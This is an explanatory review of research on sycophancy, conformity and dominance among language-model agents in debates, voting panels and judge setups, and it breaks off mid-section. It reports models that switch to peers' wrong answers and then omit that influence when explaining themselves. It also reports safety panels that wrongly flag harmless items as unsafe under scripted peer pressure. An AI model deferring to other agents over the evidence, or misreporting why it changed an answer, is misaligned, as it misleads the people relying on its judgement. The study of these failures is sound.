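# Sycophancy and dominance in discussions between language-model agents

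## How agents can agree without having judged the question

A large language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that writes replies to the text it receives. Developers often have several agents discuss one question. An agent is one running copy of a language model with its own instructions and its own view of the discussion. The agents in a group may all run on the same model (a homogeneous group) or on different ones (a heterogeneous group). As with juries and second medical opinions, the reason for using a group is that an answer is more likely to be right if several members arrive at it.

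Either sycophancy or dominance in a discussion can leave a group of agents unanimous even though most of them never judged the question. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree too much. The term originally referred to agreement with the user, but here it refers to agreement with other agents. Dominance means that one agent has much more influence over the others' positions than the rest have. Someone who sees only the final answer cannot tell whether the agents reached agreement in one of these ways or by arguing the question through.

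### The steps of a discussion

Each agent first answers the question alone. Software then shows it what the others wrote, and it answers again. One such cycle is a round, and a change of answer from one round to the next is a flip. After a set number of rounds, a majority vote, a consensus rule or a judge agent can turn the agents' last answers into a single one. A consensus rule ends the discussion once everyone agrees, while a judge reads the exchange and picks an answer. The judge can also go along with a wrong answer that is well phrased, so Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, define sycophancy for both debaters and judges as agreement that puts harmony ahead of the agent's job in the debate.

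Designs differ in what the agents read. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (Shu, 2026), each of seven agents saw the other six agents' verdicts, each with up to 400 characters of reasoning, without names and in random order. In *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal* (Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues, 2026), three agents saw only a coordinator's short summary of all three analyses, so all three second votes depended on the same few sentences.

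The best-known early version of multiagent debate comes from Du and colleagues' *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (2023). They mostly ran three agents for two rounds on OpenAI's GPT-3.5, and reported better reasoning and fewer factual errors. They already described the agents as "agreeable" and noted that groups sometimes converged on a wrong answer.

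Sharma, Tong and colleagues tested five assistants in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). When a user merely expressed doubt about a correct answer and asked "Are you sure?", the assistants often apologised and changed it. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. Training seems to be part of the cause. Developers tune assistants on people's choices between pairs of replies, and in 15,000 such pairs, matching the user's views was among the best predictors of which reply people preferred. These models are old, but the finding raised the question of what happens when the other party is also a model.

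### Deference, dominance and persuasion

Deference is moving to another agent's position because that agent holds it, without a reason that bears on the question. Suppose one agent calculates a sum as 42, reads that a second agent got 48, and switches to 48. This is persuasion if the second agent pointed out an error and the first checked and found it, but deference if the number alone would have been enough. Whether the new answer is correct does not show which occurred, because an agent can defer to a peer who is right or be persuaded by a plausible argument that is wrong.

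To test whether an agent judged the question before agreeing, an experimenter can remove the peer's reasons, or replace them with irrelevant ones, and check whether the agent still changes its answer. It also helps to remove the peer and ask the agent to think again, since a second look can change an answer without any social influence. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) includes a self-reflection control of this kind.

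An agent can dominate a group without behaving forcefully or arguing well, if it never changes its answer and the others always change theirs. Dominance and sycophancy belong together because the agent gains this influence only when the others switch to its answer. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) gives an invented but realistic example. A panel of agents at a consulting firm plans a product launch, and an agent with a strong bias towards social-media campaigns takes the lead. The others go along with it and stop discussing trade shows and business partnerships, and the plan misses the channels that suited the market.

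An agent that knows the relevant fact and states it should influence the others more than they influence it. A score such as influence asymmetry, which rises from 0 to 1 as one agent holds more of the influence, cannot by itself show whether that influence was deserved. When an agent has more influence than its reasons justify, the result is apparent consensus, meaning agreement that does not come from the agents' separate judgement of the reasons.

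### Five agents, one vote

Suppose five agents answer a question with two possible answers, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. All five are right about 17% of the time (0.7 to the fifth power), exactly four 36% of the time, and exactly three 31% of the time. The majority is therefore right about 84% of the time, well above the 70% for any single agent.

If the other four agents copy the first, the group is always unanimous and is right exactly as often as the first agent.

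| Five agents, each right 70% of the time | Group answer is right | Group is unanimous | Unanimous answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each answers separately | 84% | 17% | 99% |
| Four copy the first | 70% | 100% | 70% |

The last column shows the most serious effect of copying. When agents answer separately, unanimity is rare and is strong evidence that the answer is right, because all five would have to make the same error independently for it to be wrong. When agents copy, a unanimous answer is only as reliable as one agent's opinion, which is right 70% of the time. A three-to-two majority among separate agents is equally reliable, because two votes on each side cancel out, leaving one.

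How much accuracy a group loses by copying depends on whom it copies. If the leader is right 90% of the time and the other four agents remain at 70%, copying gives 90% and voting separately gives 89%, so the group loses no accuracy by deferring. If the leader is right 60% of the time, copying gives 60% and voting separately gives 81%. In both cases, the group's unanimity doesn't help anyone tell the good answers from the bad ones.

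Other agents' answers are evidence, so an agent can reasonably change its own answer without hearing an argument. If it is right 70% of the time and four equally accurate agents independently give the opposite answer, the four are right with a probability of about 93%. But the agent's new answer adds no evidence to those four votes, so counting it as a fifth independent vote would be a mistake. Agents can therefore each behave reasonably and still reach a consensus that overstates the evidence. The problem gets worse in later rounds, when the answers an agent reads are themselves partly copies.

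Nguyen and colleagues found this pattern in real votes. They put 1,272 questions from the United States medical licensing examination to groups of three agents, running on Qwen3-32B, Llama-3.3-70B or Llama-3.1-8B, and recorded each agent's answer before and after it read the shared report. Unanimous final answers were right in 81–94% of cases, depending on the model, when the first votes had also been unanimous, and in 58–63% when the first votes had split two to one. Split questions are harder, so the gap does not prove that discussion made the answers worse. But a split first vote did indicate that a unanimous final answer was less likely to be right, and the final count alone does not show that split.

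This loss matters to a clinic that wants to send doubtful answers to a doctor. With Qwen3-32B, if the clinic kept the 80% of answers with the most agreement, 10.2% of them would be wrong when ranked by the first votes and 15.5% when ranked by the final votes. When a lone dissenter had the only correct answer, it switched to the majority's wrong answer in 59–72% of cases. A simulation on the recorded votes showed that this tendency to follow the majority, right or wrong, was enough to explain why the final votes were worse at identifying wrong answers.

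Shu's seven agents, from seven providers, judged whether pieces of computer code were correct. After one round of discussion, the share of unanimous verdicts rose from 39.5% to 95.2%, while accuracy moved by less than one percentage point. Deference can explain only part of this rise, because asking the agents to look again without seeing their peers' responses reproduced about 80% of it. Showing them their peers' verdicts without any reasoning reproduced 91.5% of it. Full discussion added only 4.3 percentage points of unanimity over bare verdicts, so arguments contributed little to the agreement here. These figures describe the easier cases, because Shu dropped more than half of the original 600 pieces of code when at least one agent's reply contained no readable verdict, and the dropped pieces were disproportionately the contested ones.

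### Borrowed words

Much of the vocabulary comes from social psychology. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked people to compare the lengths of lines in a group whose other members had been told to give the same wrong answer. Many of them went along with it at least some of the time, despite what they could see. The term conformity comes from this work, and in discussions between agents it means deference to a majority of peers. An agent can be sycophantic without a majority, by giving way to a single confident peer. In the 1970s the psychologist Irving Janis popularised the word groupthink for what happens when a close-knit group's wish for unanimity keeps it from considering the alternatives realistically.

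Words such as "conformity" describe the behaviour of models well enough, but models may not conform for the same reasons people do. Nobody has shown, for example, that an agent conforms because it fears embarrassment. A more plausible explanation is training that rewards agreement with users, which Sharma and colleagues describe. In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) attribute conformity between agents to this kind of training.

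### Agreement without any influence

Agents can also agree on a wrong answer before they exchange any messages. Copies of one model have the same training, so a misconception in one is likely to be in all of them. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports runs in which a model answered the same question 50 separate times. On graduate-level science questions, at least 40 of GPT-4.1's 50 answers agreed in 77% of cases, and in 48% of those cases the majority answer was wrong. Deference can't explain this agreement, because there was no discussion. GPT-4.1 is well behind current systems, though Ding found similar overconfidence in a smaller check on Claude Opus 4.7.

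The 84% in the worked example therefore flatters a homogeneous group. It relies on the jury theorem that the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785, which says that a majority of better-than-chance voters becomes more reliable as the group grows, provided that they err independently. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how far from independent language models are. Nine models from seven families separately judged how pairs of sentences relate, with the majority view of 100 human annotators as the standard. The number of independent votes that such a panel is worth is

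n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ),

where k is the number of judges and φ the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the panel was worth 2.18 votes. More judges of the same sort would not have helped much, because at that correlation the formula never rises above about 2.6. When all nine agreed they were right 90.9% of the time; independent voters of the same accuracy would have been right almost without exception.

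Using different models for the agents reduces shared errors less than one would hope. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

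Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, show why diversity buys so little. If two models wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, they both accept the same false claim at the rate

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two agents have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are uncorrelated, both will be wrong 0.5% of the time. A correlation of 0.3 raises this to about 2.5%. Lowering the correlation reduces only the amount it adds to that 0.5%, and a partner from another model family may make more errors of its own. In one comparison, based on verdicts read from the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but shared acceptance of false claims fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%.

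A group can fail in this way even when one of its members has the right answer. In the tests reported in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions and the best single model on 90.5%, but at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. Discussion could recover the right answers that voting loses if the agent with the right answer persuaded the others, but not if that agent deferred to them.

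### How researchers study it

The final consensus looks the same in all these cases, so researchers need other evidence of how the agents reached it. Some experimenters use scripted peers, simulated group members whose answers they fix in advance. This isolates what made an agent change its answer, but no real group would have such a conversation. Others let every agent respond freely to questions with known answers and count how often a right answer survives, sometimes against a baseline. *Who Convinced Whom?* (2026), for example, compares discussion with separate votes that use the same amount of computing. Team tasks give members different facts or skills, so that the group succeeds only if it uses what one member alone knows. Work on model internals examines the numbers that a model computes while producing a reply, and sometimes alters them, to find where deference arises. Mathematical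 models replace agents with simple rules for updating an opinion. Researchers can then study much larger populations than they could run, but their conclusions depend on how accurate the rules are. Transcript measures estimate which agents influenced which in a finished discussion. They suit systems already in use, where nobody controlled what the agents read, but that lack of control makes it hardest for them to tell deference from persuasion by a good argument.

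## Experiments with scripted peers: when an agent gives up its own answer

The most direct test of deference needs only one real agent. An experimenter puts a question to a model and records its answer. The same question then comes again below a few lines in which supposed participants state their answers ("Participant 1: C", "Participant 2: C"), and the model answers once more. The experimenter wrote those lines in advance. Usually all the peers give the same wrong answer, and only questions that the model got right by itself count towards the result:

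conformity rate = (questions right alone but wrong after seeing the peers) / (questions right alone).

Some researchers count any wrong second answer, others only a switch to the peers' answer, so rates from different studies are not strictly comparable.

In a live group, the pressure on an agent depends on how able its peers are, who answers first and what each of them has read. A script holds these factors constant. It usually contains answers without reasons, so no argument can explain why an agent switches. Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) defend the method in *LLMs Trust Their Own* by pointing out that a model receives every message as text in its prompt, so it cannot distinguish a scripted message from one that a live agent wrote.

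This method leaves out the conversation, since scripted peers never explain themselves or back down, and the agent cannot persuade them. The agent's change of answer also affects no one else, whereas in a live group the next agent would treat it as one more vote. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) makes this criticism of most existing work, which it says covers single models under controlled influence and neglects how successive decisions build on each other.

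### How often models give way

In *Do as We Do, Not as You Think*, Weng, Chen and Wang (2025) tested 11 models on 3,299 multiple-choice reasoning questions. They compared each model's answers alone with its answers in four situations with six scripted peers. In two of these, the peers answer only the current question, either all correctly or all incorrectly. In the other two, the prompt also shows the peers' answers to earlier questions. In the Trust protocol, the peers answered the earlier questions correctly but get the current one wrong. The Doubt protocol reverses this. The model is not told which of the earlier answers were right.

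The table gives conformity rates for the largest model in each of five series. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the values set during training.

| Model | Wrong peers, no history | Trust: wrong peers with a good record | Doubt: right peers with a bad record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-27B | 39.7% | 28.4% | 66.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 14.7% | 44.4% | 69.9% |
| Qwen2-72B | 28.9% | 30.5% | 30.0% |
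| GPT-4o | 24.4% | 37.9% | 26.6% |
| Llama3.1-405B | 10.0% | 15.3% | 43.2% |
| Average | 23.5% | 31.3% | 47.2% |

In the last column, the model drops the right answer even though it gave that answer when alone and its peers give it too, apparently because the peers' record makes their answer suspect. This is social influence, but in the opposite direction from conformity. Qwen2-7B, a small model that followed wrong peers on 95.3% of questions, did comparatively well in the Doubt protocol (27.5%), probably because it also copied the peers when they were right.

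Larger models generally resisted their peers better. Weng and colleagues computed an independence rate, the share of questions a model answers correctly alone that it also answers correctly under both the Trust and Doubt protocols. This rate rose from 19.6% for Qwen2-7B to 57.6% for Qwen2-72B. A longer history increased conformity. Llama3-70B's conformity rate in the Trust protocol rose from 33.9% with one earlier round to 44.4% with five.

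Models often don't admit that their peers influenced them when asked why they switched answers. Weng and colleagues questioned two models about 514 answers that had moved with the peers or under their influence. Llama3-70B admitted the influence in 160 of 254 cases and Qwen2-72B in 7 of 260.

These models are all well behind today's best, but the newest models also change their answers when peers disagree. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested two models each from OpenAI (GPT-6 Sol and Luna), Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5) and Google (Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 4 Argon). Each model had to fill the gap in ten English sentences. A model's answers vary from run to run, so a single changed answer may be chance. The researchers therefore asked each question 100 times without peers and 100 times with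 each group size, and compared the answers.

The peers always chose the word that the model picked less often. With ten peers, that word's share of the model's picks rose by 49 percentage points on average if the model sometimes offered it unprompted. The share rose by 30 points for a word close in meaning that the model had never offered, and did not rise for one far off in meaning. For words the models had offered unprompted, Claude Opus 5.5 shifted least (33 points) and Gemini 3.8 Flash most (73 points). Several words can fit a gap, so a model that switched to the peers' word had not necessarily made a mistake.

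### When following the group is reasonable

All these rates are open to the same objection, that an agent that follows six unanimous peers may be right to do so given the evidence. In the earlier example, four independent peers, each as accurate as the agent (70%), were enough to justify a switch. With six such peers, the odds in their favour are (0.7/0.3)⁵, or about 69 to 1, so the agent should switch.

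Switching then counts as an error. The experimenter keeps only the questions that the agent got right and makes every peer wrong, although six such peers would all be wrong on fewer than one question in a thousand. Real models share errors, so this would happen more often in practice, but an agent cannot tell when it is in one of these cases. A perfectly rational agent that took the peers at face value could score close to 100% on a conformity test. The rates in the table above therefore measure how often an agent can be misled, but do not show whether it reasons badly.

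Some findings fit the charitable reading, that an agent weighs its own knowledge against its peers'. *Conformity in Large Language Models* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested four small open-weight models (ones that anyone can download and run) with up to nine peers. It measured a model's confidence on multiple-choice questions by the probability the model gave to its chosen option. Models started out more confident on questions where they never gave way than on those where they did. Llama-3-8B also conformed more in subjects it was worse at, with a correlation of −0.78 between accuracy and conformity across 57 subjects.

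The type of question also matters. In *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance-Receptivity Frontier*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) report that 23 open-weight models gave up a right answer on 22.8% of multiple-choice questions and on 71.0% of questions that required them to recall a fact without options. Perhaps models are less sure of an answer when they have no options to check it against.

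Another result from Zhu and colleagues is harder to explain as rational weighing of evidence. When they replaced each peer's separate line with a single sentence saying that all the earlier participants had chosen B, conformity fell substantially, even though the evidence was the same. In one example they examined, the model's internal weighting had concentrated on the repeated answer. So at least in these small models, part of the conformity came from repetition of the letter.

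To judge whether an agent gives its peers too much weight, one has to know how much they deserve. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, supplied that number. In their medical task, a model playing a clinician sees one symptom that points to the correct diagnosis with a probability of 66.7%, then reads the diagnoses of one to three colleagues who are each right 66.7% of the time. If m colleagues all contradict the symptom, and every source has accuracy q, the odds in favour of their diagnosis are

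(q / (1 − q))^(m − 1).

With three colleagues, the odds that their diagnosis is right come to 4 to 1, a probability of 80%. The agent should follow them, and an observer can say how confident it should be.

Nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, picked the likelier option 85–94% of the time when the evidence favoured it least, and almost always when the evidence was stronger. Zhong and colleagues then estimated how much weight the models gave to each source, where 1 is the correct weight. The models gave every source too little weight in the medical task and in an investment task whose sources were 70% accurate. They gave the peers too much weight (above 1.55) and their own evidence too little (0.81) only in a legal task, where each source was right 55% of the time.

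Zhong and colleagues interpret this as something like a wish to fit in that takes over when the evidence is poor. Errors in calculating with nearly even odds could produce the same result. The prompts also stated each source's reliability and told the models to reason step by step. The test shows that models can weigh peers' answers sensibly when told how reliable those peers are, but an agent in a real discussion seldom has that information.

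### Right peers, wrong peers and silent peers

Following peers does less harm if it also corrects mistakes. Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), in *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, measured both the harm and the correction in four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 2,500 questions and six peers. In the baseline, the peers disagreed among themselves. Compared with that baseline, unanimously wrong peers raised the share of right answers that became wrong from 15.6% to 62.9%. Unanimously right peers raised the share of wrong answers that became right by less, from 32.7% to 51.5%.

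The baseline makes the bias towards error look stronger than it is. Three of the six disagreeing peers gave the right answer and the other three each gave a different wrong one, so the baseline group already leaned towards the truth. The gap between the end points, 62.9% and 51.5%, is much smaller. Part of this remaining gap may reflect difficulty, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge, because the questions a model gets wrong alone tend to be harder.

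The averages also combine very different models. Qwen2.5-7B nearly always followed unanimous peers, giving up 95.5% of its right answers and correcting 98.2% of its wrong ones. Gemma-2-9B rarely changed its answer, giving up 18.4% of its right answers and correcting 5.0% of its wrong ones. Neither model seems to have been very good at telling right peers from wrong ones, and Hussain and Nielbo found that most attempts to make models resist wrong peers also made them less receptive to right ones.

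In another condition, all six peers said they were unsure and gave no answer. The models still changed their own answers in 25.3% of cases, ranging from 7.4% for Qwen2.5-7B to about 44% for Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. As in Shu's live groups, a second look alone can change many answers. A study that compares only the answers models give alone with those they give after seeing wrong peers will therefore count some of this instability as conformity.

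### Going along to be accepted

Social psychologists distinguish informational conformity, in which people treat others' answers as evidence, from normative conformity, in which they go along to be accepted or to avoid conflict. The objection that conformity can be rational applies only to informational conformity. Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) looked for normative conformity in *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity* by using a question with no right answer.

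A model plays one of 20 people at a meeting who vote on whether to display a banana or an apple in a room. The prompt gives it a private preference for one fruit and reports that the peers it asked, four in the main comparison, prefer the other. Only one sentence of the prompt varies, making the ballot either secret or named and visible to everyone. A voter who cared only about displaying the better fruit would have no reason to vote differently when the ballot is visible.

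Four of the six models, run 120 times in each condition, sided with the peers more often when the ballot was named. Llama-3.1-70B sided with them every time. GPT-5.1 barely reacted to the named ballot, but it conformed much more once the prompt added that the vote would count in its performance review. A hint that the peers had inspected the room's walls and lighting, which gives a reason to treat them as better informed, raised conformity in every model except Llama-3.1-8B, which didn't react to anything.

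So a model can respond to its audience as well as to the evidence. This doesn't show that an audience makes models give up right answers. The preference came from the prompt, not the model, and giving way to colleagues over a fruit bowl is arguably considerate. The models may also have been imitating how a person would vote at such a meeting. Bito and colleagues established that the behaviour occurs, but a model could behave this way without wanting approval.

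### Unanimity and the number of peers

In Asch's experiments with people, a single ally who gave the right answer cut conformity from about 32% to 5.5%. A dissenting peer affects models less reliably. Zhu and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B was influenced by peers who all gave the same wrong answer, but hardly at all by peers whose wrong answers were scattered at random. Adding one peer with a different wrong answer to an otherwise unanimous group clearly reduced conformity in Gemma2 and Llama-3, and reduced it less in Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed little to begin with. But Weng and colleagues found that Qwen2-72B conformed more when one of six peers disagreed with the others in the Trust protocol, about 40% of the time instead of 30%.

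The most systematic data come from Soffer and colleagues, who tested 12 open-weight models on nine tasks with seven peers. One peer with the right answer did not reduce conformity on average (13.3% without this ally, 14.1% with it). All four models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed slightly less, but five of the smaller ones conformed more. The large models' conformity kept falling with each further ally, from 7.1% with none to 1.3% with three. The small and medium models mostly kept giving the wrong answer until the right one had about as many supporters, so they seem to have gone by the number of peers on each side.

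Findings differ on how the number of peers affects an agent's answers. For the newest models, Rajasekaran and Vasileiou found that one peer shifted answers between plausible words by 22 points, and going from five to ten added almost nothing. In *When Your AI Agent Succumbs to Peer-Pressure*, Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025) asked yes-or-no questions about opinions and values, such as support for green energy, and told the model what percentage of its peers disagreed. The response was S-shaped, flat at first and then steep around a threshold. Gemini 1.5 Flash changed its answer only when more than 70% of its peers disagreed, while GPT-4o mini did so when only a minority disagreed. Because thresholds vary this much, a result about "three peers" or "a majority" in one model is weak evidence about another.

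### Peers of one's own kind

If models used peers only as evidence, labels unrelated to accuracy should make no difference. Soffer and colleagues told each model that it belonged to a group and labelled the seven peers as members of the same group or another. The labels were AI or human, the model's own family or GPT, and the arbitrary names "Group Blue" or "Group Green". The majority was always wrong, and without labels the models followed it on 13.3% of the questions they had solved alone.

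Labelling the wrong majority as the model's own group raised the rate at which models followed it to 16.7% on average, and labelling it as the other group lowered the rate to 7.6%. The meaningless colours had the largest effect, with rates of 16.4% for the model's own colour and 4.2% for the other. With the AI and human labels, models followed a wrong AI majority 17.4% of the time and a wrong human one 11.8%, though the human figure did not differ significantly from the rate without labels. People shifted in the same directions in an earlier experiment, but by much more, from 32% to 58% for their own group and to 8% for the other.

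Adding one peer who gave the right answer made the pattern stranger:

| Wrong majority from | No ally | Right ally from the model's own group | Right ally from the other group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own group | 16.7% | 16.4% | 21.4% |
| The other group | 7.6% | 5.2% | 8.3% |

When an outsider contradicted the model's own group, the model followed its group more, even though the outsider was right. Evidence alone can't explain this. The contrast may have drawn attention to the labels.

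The low figures for the other group shouldn't count as evidence of good judgement, because Soffer and colleagues never tested a majority that was right. A model that discounts the other colour's answers regardless of their content would presumably reject correct ones too. Letting the models reason before answering halved the rate in the condition without labels, to 6.7%, and removed most of the group effects. These effects may be weaker in the strongest current models, which usually reason before they answer, but all 12 models tested were older and had no more than 72 billion parameters.

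A safety credential had a similar effect to a group label, but a stronger one. Conformity rose to 19.6% when the wrong majority consisted of "safety-aligned" or "safety-audited" systems and fell to 6.2% when the peers lacked the credential. A safety credential is a better reason to trust a peer than a "blue" label, but a safety audit is weak evidence that a system can solve a logic puzzle, and the model's only evidence of the credential was a statement in the prompt.

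### When the whole panel reads the same message

Developers sometimes have several models vote on whether a piece of content is unsafe, hoping that the majority will overrule individual mistakes. *Social Pressure Breaks Majority Voting in LLM Safety Panels* (Hu and Qu, 2026) tested this with six open-weight models and six datasets. Each model judged an item alone, then judged it again after reading responses from six scripted peers, who either all gave the wrong verdict or all abstained. The panel flagged an item if at least four of the six models did.

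| False alarms on harmless items | Average model | Panel |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 36.4% | 21.6% |
| After six peers who abstain | 56.5% | 43.0% |
| After six peers who say "unsafe" | 87.5% | 100% |

One item was a question about the best way to gut a fish. All six models called it safe on their own but switched to unsafe after the peers called it unsafe.

The abstaining peers are the most useful part of the design because they help isolate the effect of the wrong message. The average model's false alarms rose by 51 points between the first row and the last, but 20 of those points appeared before any peer had given a verdict, which leaves only 31 attributable to the message itself.

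The panel's collapse follows from arithmetic. If six models each raise a false alarm with probability 0.875, independently of one another, the chance that at least four do so is

15(0.875)⁴(0.125)² + 6(0.875)⁵(0.125) + (0.875)⁶ ≈ 0.97.

Using each model's own rate, Hu and Qu get 100%, the figure they observed. A majority vote removes errors made by a minority of members, but when most members make the same error, the group always makes it too.

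The panel missed only slightly more harmful content after wrong peers (7.7%) than after silent ones (6.3%). Across the six models, 75.3% of pushes towards "unsafe" succeeded, compared with 16.8% of pushes towards "safe". These two figures come from different mixes of models and items, so the gap does not establish that models generally lean towards caution. Qwen2.5-7B almost always changed its answer after either kind of push, while Qwen2.5-32B usually kept it.

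One result seems to conflict with the finding that models conform more when they are less certain. Models changed their verdict to "unsafe" on 85.7% of the harmless items they had rated 0 out of 10 for harm, compared with 65.0% of those they had rated higher. However, a harm rating does not measure confidence, and some of these models changed their verdicts even when the peers abstained.

A reviewer who flags something that six colleagues call unsafe may be acting sensibly, so the objection that deferring can be rational applies here too. But this doesn't justify the panel's verdict, because all six models read the same message and the vote counted it as six separate judgements.

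Hu and Qu repeated the individual test on four OpenAI models, with up to 40 harmless items from each of three datasets. GPT-3.5 Turbo switched to "unsafe" on every item it had first judged safe, and GPT-4o mini switched on 78–95%, depending on the dataset. GPT-4.1 mini switched on only 8–20%, but the newer GPT-5.4 mini switched on 12–58%. When the peers abstained, all four models switched on less than 10%, so the peers' verdict caused almost all of the switches in these models.

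## Free debates on questions with known answers

In a free debate, all the agents write their own messages, so both right and wrong answers can spread through the group. This is closer to real use than a debate with scripted peers, but it makes it harder to tell why an agent changed its answer.

### The disagreement collapse rate

Yao and colleagues describe the state of a debate at any moment by whether the agents agree and whether anyone is right:

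| | At least one agent is right | No agent is right |
|---|---|---|
| All agents agree | Positive agreement | Negative agreement |
| Agents disagree | Positive disagreement | Negative disagreement |

Discussion has most to offer in positive disagreement, because one agent already has the right answer and the others only need to recognise it. The disagreement collapse rate (DCR) measures how often this fails:

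DCR = (questions that start in positive disagreement and do not end in positive agreement) / (questions that start in positive disagreement).

Yao and colleagues measured the collapse rate in two designs. In one, agents read each other's answers and replied for five rounds, without a judge. In the other, a judge running on Qwen3-32B read the debate and had to pick one debater's answer. The debaters ran on Qwen3-32B, with its extended reasoning switched off, or on Llama-3.3-70B. They answered 1,000 exam-style multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro and the validation questions from CommonsenseQA, which covers everyday knowledge. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with the collapse rate in brackets. For mixed groups, "one agent" is the better of the two models.

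| Group | MMLU-Pro: one agent | Debate | Debate with judge | CommonsenseQA: one agent | Debate | Debate with judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two Qwen | 66.5 | 66.6 (62.7) | 71.1 (45.8) | 85.5 | 83.6 (81.7) | 86.7 (41.3) |
| Two Llama | 62.9 | 62.0 (62.1) | 65.6 (36.8) | 85.0 | 83.7 (86.4) | 85.3 (41.2) |
| Qwen and Llama | 66.5 | 65.8 (55.3) | 72.3 (41.6) | 85.5 | 81.0 (80.4) | 86.5 (35.5) |
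| Three Qwen | 66.5 | 72.1 (31.7) | 72.8 (36.4) | 85.5 | 85.6 (43.4) | 86.1 (50.0) |
| Three Llama | 62.9 | 65.2 (36.6) | 66.3 (31.3) | 85.0 | 84.5 (49.4) | 85.4 (38.9) |
| Two Qwen, one Llama | 66.5 | 73.0 (27.5) | 74.2 (36.8) | 85.5 | 85.9 (43.3) | 86.7 (59.1) |
| One Qwen, two Llama | 66.5 | 70.4 (33.3) | 72.3 (51.3) | 85.5 | 84.9 (51.6) | 86.4 (50.0) |

Two Llama agents did worst at settling disagreements on CommonsenseQA. When exactly one of them had the right answer, they eventually agreed on it in only about 14% of cases, and the pair was slightly less accurate than a single agent. Without a judge, no pair beat a single agent by more than 0.2 percentage points on either CommonsenseQA or MMLU-Pro. All four three-agent groups beat a single agent on MMLU-Pro, by 2.3 to 6.5 points, but their accuracy on CommonsenseQA was within 0.6 points of a single agent's.

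The gains on MMLU-Pro do not show that discussion helped. Yao and colleagues compared three agents after five rounds with one agent's single answer, and did not report the accuracy of a simple vote among the three agents' first answers. Such a vote can raise accuracy without any discussion, as in the earlier example of five agents who are each right 70% of the time.

The collapse rate is also harder to interpret than its name suggests, because it counts unresolved disagreements as collapses. Two agents who never change their first answers score 100%, the same as two who always settle on the wrong answer, although only the second pair has lost a right answer. A group of three that ends two to one in favour of the right answer is correct by majority vote but still counts as a collapse. The rate can therefore rise even when accuracy improves. When Yao and colleagues added a judge to the group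 of two Qwen agents and one Llama agent on CommonsenseQA, the collapse rate rose from 43.3% to 59.1% while accuracy rose by 0.7 points.

A judge always decides, so no disagreement can persist, and the rate measures how often the judge picked a wrong answer when a right one was available. If one of two debaters is right, a judge choosing at random would pick the wrong answer 50% of the time. The judges of two-agent debates did so 36–46% of the time, which is only a little better than chance.

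These rates also apply to only a minority of questions. In the two-agent debates on MMLU-Pro, about 10% of all questions started in positive disagreement and failed to reach positive agreement. Since the collapse rate was about 62%, roughly one question in six must have started in positive disagreement.

To test whether sycophancy was the cause, Yao and colleagues had another model, GPT-5-mini, read the exchanges and rate from 0 to 100 how far each agent echoed the others instead of reasoning independently. Across the CommonsenseQA settings, this score correlated at 0.902 with how often agents gave up right answers during a disagreement. But they had instructed GPT-5-mini to look for agents that changed their answers to match the others without independent reasoning. Giving up a right answer for a peer's wrong one readily fits that description, so the two measures partly count the same switches.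 GPT-5-mini also had only the text that an agent wrote when it switched, and agents often leave their peers' influence out of such explanations. The correlation is consistent with sycophancy causing lost answers, but it would probably be high even if plausible arguments had persuaded many of the agents.

### From peacemaker to troublemaker

Yao and colleagues also used eight versions of the instructions to vary how agreeable the debaters were told to be. These ranged from level 1, the "troublemaker", an agent that puts accuracy first even if this means disagreeing, to level 8, the "peacemaker", an agent that mainly tries to please the others even if this makes it less accurate. With a ninth setting that had no such instructions, there were 45 combinations for two copies of the same model and 81 for a pair of different models.

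Pairs of peacemakers tended to do badly, but the instructions about manners had a modest effect on accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, two Qwen agents scored between 82.0% and 83.9% across all combinations of instructions, and 83.6% with no such instructions. Qwen paired with Llama scored between 79.0% and 82.1%, and 81.0% without the instructions. The largest gap between the best and worst combinations was 5.9 points, for the mixed pair on MMLU-Pro.

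Yao and colleagues recommend combining peacemakers with troublemakers, so that at least one agent challenges the group and another can be persuaded. The evidence for this is weak. The combination did best in a group of three on CommonsenseQA, but one pair of agents did best on the same questions when both were troublemakers. Picking the best of 81 settings on the same questions used to score them also inflates the best setting's score, since chance alone would put one setting a point or so ahead.

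How agreeable the judge was told to be hardly affected its accuracy. Even a judge told to please the debaters stayed accurate, perhaps because it had to choose one debater's answer and could not please both sides when they disagreed.

### Weaker members and lost answers

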